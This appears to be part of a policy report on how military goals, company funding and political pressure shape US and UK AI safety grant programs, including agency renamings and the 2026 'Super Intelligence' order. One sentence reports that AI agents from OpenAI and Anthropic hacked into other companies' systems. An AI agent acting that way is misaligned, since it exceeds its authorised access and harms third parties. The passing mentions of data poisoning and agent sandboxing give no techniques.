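Eleven of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists are military or intelligence bodies, and only NSF and CAISI are civilian. This probably affects the research, and the challenge report contains a clear example. One of the challenges in the first list concerned AI systems that keep learning after deployment, which enemies could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA wrote that the challenge "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks." The program was therefore the wrong one for a researcher who suspected that such systems shouldn't be used in weapons at all and wanted money to find out.

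The same priority appears in the sandboxing challenge, whose goal is to contain AI agents without making them less effective on their missions. Engineers always face this tradeoff, and a safeguard gives no protection if soldiers switch it off. Still, if containment and effectiveness conflict, the program's purpose gives researchers a reason to look for the solution that gives up less effectiveness.

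AI Forge declares national security as its goal, so officers who favor military uses aren't displacing it. Goal displacement could still happen within that goal if officers came to pursue adoption rather than safety. NSF says the program's hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Agencies can count adoptions, but it is much harder to tell whether the adopted systems were safe enough to use. DARPA's own report warns that fluent automated explanations of AI behavior could lead people to trust a system too much, and that misplaced trust would be hard to detect in a program judged by adoption.

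The AI companies' role in AI Forge raises the question of capture. They helped choose the challenges, and DARPA tells them the program will let them draw on the country's best university talent, build credibility in national security and help shape how the next AI systems are verified. DARPA says it chose problems that companies would otherwise neglect because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is hard to believe for some of the fifteen challenges. For example, a company that sells AI agents to businesses has every reason to stop attackers from hijacking them. But the program asks for open-source licenses on what the teams produce, so a company that benefits can't keep the results from its rivals.

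The British institute takes money directly from companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Because it pools the money and runs the selection itself, no single company should be able to steer a grant. But researchers may propose what they think the companies would like, and the list of grants would then look much the same as if the companies had steered it.

### Visible activity

A new program has to report something before it has results. DARPA wrote that the nearly 130 responses to its June request validated an urgent national demand for the program. The responses do show that many universities want research money, but that was already clear. Each response was at most eight pages long and non-binding. The website lists 129 "participating institutions", close to the number of responses, so the list probably includes many universities that will never receive an award.

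To the program's credit, the same website displayed three zeros. GovSignals also has its own reasons for showing counters, since it sells the platform to government customers and advertises its dashboards on the same page.

The Department of War seems aware of the problem with such numbers. The release that gives the $40 million figure also describes an internal review of defense research, which found that activity counts and spending rates help with financial oversight but don't measure what a portfolio achieves. The department is designing new measures meant to avoid rewarding "volume instead of mission outcomes," and will begin with a limited pilot. These measures are for defense laboratories and research centers that AI Forge excludes, so they won't apply to its university teams.

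DARPA says success for AI Forge will mean new techniques and a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Tools and benchmarks can be counted, and a partnership can last for decades without making any AI system safer.

### What a comparison would need

The programs in the table differ from NSF's in length of staff terms, declared mission, country, year, grant size and who is invited to apply. If the Alignment Project's grants were bolder than NSF's, any of these differences could be the reason.

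Who gets hired matters too. ARIA knew what Dalrymple wanted to fund when it hired him. His program may be unusual because he is, and a cautious person on the same short contract might have built a cautious program.

Outside experts could still rate how conventional the published grants are, without seeing the funder's name. The ratings would need to compare projects from about the same year. NSF's program made about twenty awards, and the Alignment Project made 60 in its first round. Even if both programs had made their awards in the same month, their shares of conventional projects would have to differ by around 36 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it could miss a substantial one. AI Forge can't be included until it names the projects it has funded.

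## Political pressure on wording and topics

American and British politicians have changed the official vocabulary for AI safety several times since 2023. If program officers avoid describing research as a way to prevent human extinction because politicians dislike that description, the wording of their programs should change after politicians object to it. Each intervention has a date, so the order of events can be checked.

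NSF published the call for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in February 2023 and announced the first awards that October. The call left out extinction and loss of control. Congress's most direct intervention in AI safety grants came that December, too late to have led the officers to write about tail risks instead of extinction.

### The House letter

In late 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards, was setting up the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which planned to pay outside groups for research. On December 14, six members of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director about those plans. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Valerie Foushee's office, 2023) lists the signers, three Republicans and three Democrats, including the committee's chairman.

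The members wrote that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and hadn't improved through criticism by outside experts, and that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They expected NIST to hold its grantees to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

Asking how an agency will choose its grantees is a large part of a science committee's job, and the committee's questions did not order the agency to avoid existential risk. But an officer could easily conclude from them that the safest grantee is one with many peer-reviewed papers in an established field. People who study how to control AI systems that don't exist yet are less likely to have that record.

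The signers were not trying to keep NIST away from the subject. Ten weeks later, three of them (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte) joined three other members in asking for another $10 million to establish the same institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office.

Suppose a NIST officer had then rejected a proposal about human extinction. The officer might have feared another letter, believed that Congress had asked for more conventional research, or agreed with the members that the proposal was weak. The rejection would look the same in each case, but the three motives lead to different behavior over time.

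| | Self-protection | Direction by elected officials | Scientific judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When wording or topics change | After politicians attack similar work, without any instruction | After an instruction | After new evidence, or when the officers or reviewers change |
| If politicians change their minds | Officers return to the subject slowly | Officers follow quickly | Officers carry on as before |
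| Where nobody has given an instruction | Officers stay away from awkward subjects | Officers use their own preferences | Officers fund what they think is strongest |

Only self-protection counts as goal displacement here. Because an officer can have all three motives at once, evidence with dates can at most show which one had the most influence.

### New names in London and Washington

On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the effects of technology on society, objected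 to dropping bias from the institute's focus.

Ministers did not push the institute away from extreme risks. They kept catastrophic risks and dropped bias in hiring algorithms, an established research topic with many published methods. The institute later launched the Alignment Project, which did not reverse anything ministers had said.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The department also told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

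"Demonstrable" is the word that matters most for existential-risk research. An evaluator can test today whether a model helps a novice write malware, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that people will permanently lose control of a future system. The instruction therefore favors near-term work without forbidding other work. Many scientists would have chosen the same word anyway, because demonstrable risks are easier to study.

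What counts as demonstrable can also change while the instruction stays the same. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. NIST now lists in its news key practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI systems. Many reviewers in 2023 would have found a proposal on containing runaway agents speculative, but by 2026 an officer could defend it by citing a recent accident.

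#### What NIST asked of its partners

NIST ran a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that advised on AI safety. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new version of the members' agreement dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." A researcher at a partner organization, who wouldn't be named for fear of reprisals, told Wired that ignoring fairness could leave discriminatory algorithms unchecked.

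This is the most direct report of the government removing the term "AI safety" from researchers' instructions, but it concerns a cooperation agreement, not a grant. NIST changed the text, so a partner who then stopped using the term would be following NIST's change. The researcher's fear of speaking openly is better evidence of self-protection, though it comes from one person.

The consortium's name changed more than a year later. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports NIST's explanation that the group's broader goals now include AI innovation and adoption, and that the change was needed to carry out the president's AI Action Plan. The article also notes that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order because it "hinders AI innovation." Voters could read that promise before NIST changed anything,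 which makes the renaming a very clear case of lawful direction.

NIST's AI consortium dropped "safety" from its name but still covers some of the subject. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium's six task groups include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. It also notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members' work changed after the renaming.

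### Grant staff under review

Most of the pressure on American grant staff was unrelated to AI. In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, such as those for diversity programs and research on misinformation. It argued that research on combating misinformation could be used to infringe on protected speech. By the summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants. Researchers at the University of California sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to restore many of their grants.

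Misinformation, bias and fairness are among the more conventional concerns people associate with AI, and NIST had just removed bias and fairness from its agreement. In 2025, a program officer who wanted to stay out of trouble therefore had more reason to avoid studies of whether chatbots mislead voters than studies of whether future AI systems might escape human control. Existential risk may have been the politically awkward part of AI safety in 2023, but that no longer seemed true two years later.

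On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that affected program officers' work directly. It required each agency to name a senior political appointee to review new funding announcements and awards. Appointees were to use their own judgment rather than routinely defer to others, and peer review was to remain advisory. Awards had to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable, and agencies were to write grants that they could end if priorities changed.

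In the order, the White House claimed that federal grants had paid for drag shows in Ecuador and training in critical race theory, and cited a study that classed more than a quarter of new NSF grants as diversity or other "far-left" work. It also raised complaints that many scientists share, including irreproducible results and an application process that favors those who can afford professional grant writers. Critics doubted appointees' scientific judgment and replied that researchers can't plan several years of work around changing political priorities. Political review also slowed NIH in committing its funds.

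Besides affecting wording, the order tells agencies to spread awards among a broad range of recipients instead of "repeat players" and to include clear benchmarks for measuring success. An officer who follows it will therefore feel more pressure to fund a wider range of recipients and show measurable progress.

The requirement to advance the president's priorities could help AI safety, though, because the AI Action Plan, published two weeks earlier, had already recommended the research that AI Forge now covers on national security grounds. But an officer who wants to fund a topic that isn't in the plan has to argue for it.

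#### Lists of words

In 2026 Nature reported that NIH was screening applications against a list of 235 disfavored terms. NSF staff had similarly screened existing grants in February 2025, according to the Washington Post. The list that circulated at NSF included "biases," which is also the name for some of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A proposal about the mathematics of machine learning could therefore match the list even if it had nothing to do with discrimination.

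A person presumably reads the proposals that a list flags and dismisses the obviously mistaken matches. But this takes time, and applicants who don't know how patient the reader will be can avoid a match by writing "parameters."

To enforce a ban on a research topic, an agency has to recognize the research itself, whereas a word list catches only research described in the expected terms. Word lists are therefore a poor way to carry out a policy, and people readily learn to avoid the listed words.

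### Evidence that people change their wording

The best evidence of this pressure predates AI safety programs. In April 2003 the New York Times reported that federal health officials had privately advised AIDS researchers to keep phrases such as "needle exchange" and "men who sleep with men" out of their grant applications, because the phrases might attract attention from Congress or the health department. The aim was to hide the subject so that the government could keep funding it. In the table's terms, the advice was self-protection, and it may well have protected the agency's goal too.

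Later that year, members of Congress questioned a list of NIH grants, many of them on sexual behavior. Most of the grants survived, but when the sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 researchers whose grants had been caught up in the controversy, about half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. People who felt wronged may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

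In a third case, NPR reported in 2017 that the number of new NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or public summary had fallen by about 40% in a year, while phrases such as "extreme weather" seemed to be becoming more common. Officers can help write those summaries, so it's unclear from the count who changed the wording. Some of the fall may also reflect fewer grants on the subject.

The gap between Kempner's half and quarter is what we would expect, because rewording a grant sacrifices less than replacing it. Suppose an officer thinks a phrase adds a 2% chance that someone will cancel a grant. Deleting the phrase loses nothing, so even a 0.1% risk would be reason enough. Now suppose the officer can remove the risk only by funding the next proposal on the list, which is worth 90% as much. That switch makes sense only if the risk of cancellation exceeds 10%. Mild pressure should therefore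 often change the wording of grants but rarely change which proposals get funded.

An officer edits the wording of an abstract after the project has been chosen, so the edit doesn't affect who applies. Deleting "loss of control" from a solicitation can, because people who work on the subject may decide that the program isn't for them. An officer who removed the phrase as a harmless precaution would then see few applications on the subject and might conclude that nobody was interested.

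None of these three cases concerns AI safety or measures officers' own choices of projects. For AI safety, the evidence consists of what agencies published or left out, including NSF's omission of extinction in 2023 and NIST's revised agreement in 2025. No one seems to have compared applicants' drafts with their published abstracts.

### The White House adopts "Super Intelligence"

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. It is the central term in most arguments that AI could cause human extinction, so a cautious program officer writing a call for proposals in 2023 had good reason to leave it out. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term.

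Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text of Trump's order, which requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to alter existing grants, contracts or regulations. The order defines the new term as exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, although the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition.

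The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago. According to the Hindustan Times, the name change was also meant to improve public opinion of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The newspaper cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* argues more bluntly that a change of terminology is not a technological strategy.

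Agencies complied quickly. In a September 10 statement, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, still wrote about "harnessing AI." He also told researchers that NSF's direction was consistent with the White House's vision for science. By October 6, NSF's page *Super Intelligence* described the agency as a major funder of "SI research." NIST last edited its own topic page, *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

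CAISI also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to an official page. Its published duties are nearly word for word those that Commerce announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and without the references to one of NIST's laboratories. The center must still focus on "demonstrable risks," which directs its work toward present-day weapons and cyberattacks, even though its new name refers to superintelligence.

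The White House has adopted the term "super intelligence" but not the worry associated with it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. Yet the companies that signed his voluntary accord agreed to let independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is very close to a definition of alignment. A program officer looking for guidance from above would conclude that arguments about extinction are unwelcome but that checking whether AI does what it is supposed to do is acceptable.

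#### Which funding followed

Several funding announcements used the new wording by late November 2026.

| Announcement | Agency | Money or places | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential SI Challenge supplements | NSF | Up to $100,000 each | Help school students and teachers build projects with AI |
| Super Intelligence-Native Instruments | NSF | Up to $75 million over five years | Equip automated laboratories |
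| Genesis Mission Fellows | NASA | 10 doctoral students | Use AI in science and engineering |

MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) explains that the competition began in August 2025 as the Presidential AI Challenge and was renamed on October 13, 2026. Two weeks later, NSF offered current grantees extra money to support competing teams. The officers changed little besides the name, since the competition still asked students to solve real-world problems with AI.

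The other two are new, according to Black Engineer's *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives* and Qazinform's *NASA launches 10 fellowships for next-generation SI researchers*, but neither is about safety. On November 24, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft guide that is closer to the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the guide offers no research money. In AI safety, "uplift" means how much an AI system increases what a person can do, for example in making a weapon.

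Calls adopted the language of superintelligence within a month, but none sought research on controlling it. Eight weeks is a short time to prepare such a call, however. NSF and Open Philanthropy negotiated for about a year before the 2023 call appeared, and an officer who started drafting a safety program on the day of the order would probably not have finished. The lack of a call is, so far, weak evidence that officers are avoiding the subject.

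The speed of the rewording is also weaker evidence than it seems, because officers had been ordered to make the change. It shows that they obeyed but doesn't show what they would have written on their own. The topics of AI Forge came from the Action Plan, so they are somewhat better evidence that officers follow their superiors into a subject instead of always avoiding it. However, those officers had also been given an instruction.

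The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy, has 120 days to recommend a response to the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to TechRadar. Its recommendations, due in early 2027, may provide a better test of whether officers are only following political direction. If the group recommends safety research in general terms, officers will have political support for funding it but will still have to decide which kind. If they then fund only robustness tests despite strong proposals on loss of control, it would be hard to attribute that choice to political pressure alone.

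Control over some of this work is also moving closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISI mainly evaluates models, so the move may not affect grants. But if the White House runs a program directly, the program's staff have less room to replace the president's goal with another or to protect a subject the president dislikes.

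#### A problem for anyone counting words

The new vocabulary makes searching grant abstracts for "superintelligence" an unreliable way to study existential-risk framing. Before September 2026, such a search would have returned a small and fairly informative set of projects. From then on, it may return new awards for any use of AI, including school competitions and laboratory equipment. A researcher who didn't know about the order could conclude that federal officers had suddenly become interested in the most extreme scenarios.

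Terms such as "extinction," "loss of control" and "deceptive" should be more reliable indicators of a grant's topic because the order doesn't cover them. They still have to be read in context, since "loss of control" can also refer to a car skidding. Abstracts from before the change should remain as officers and researchers wrote them, because the order exempts existing grants.

### The drafts that appointees review

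Under the August 2025 order, an appointee reviews the funding announcements that officers draft before the agency publishes them. Comparing the drafts with the published versions could help separate the three explanations. If a draft included work on loss of control and the published version doesn't, the appointee probably removed it, which is direction from above. If no draft mentioned it, the officers left it out themselves, either to protect themselves or because they didn't think the work was good enough.

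Separating those last two motives takes another source. Officers' emails with one another or interviews with people who have left might help. The simplest question to ask a former officer is what they would have funded if nobody outside the program could see the titles. Officers who name the projects they actually funded were exercising scientific judgment, unless they misremember their motives.

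Outsiders would have trouble getting the drafts, because federal law lets agencies withhold many documents that record their internal deliberations. Congress could ask for them, as could the agencies' own inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste. An agency could also run the comparison itself, but its leaders would be checking whether their own appointees had frightened the staff.
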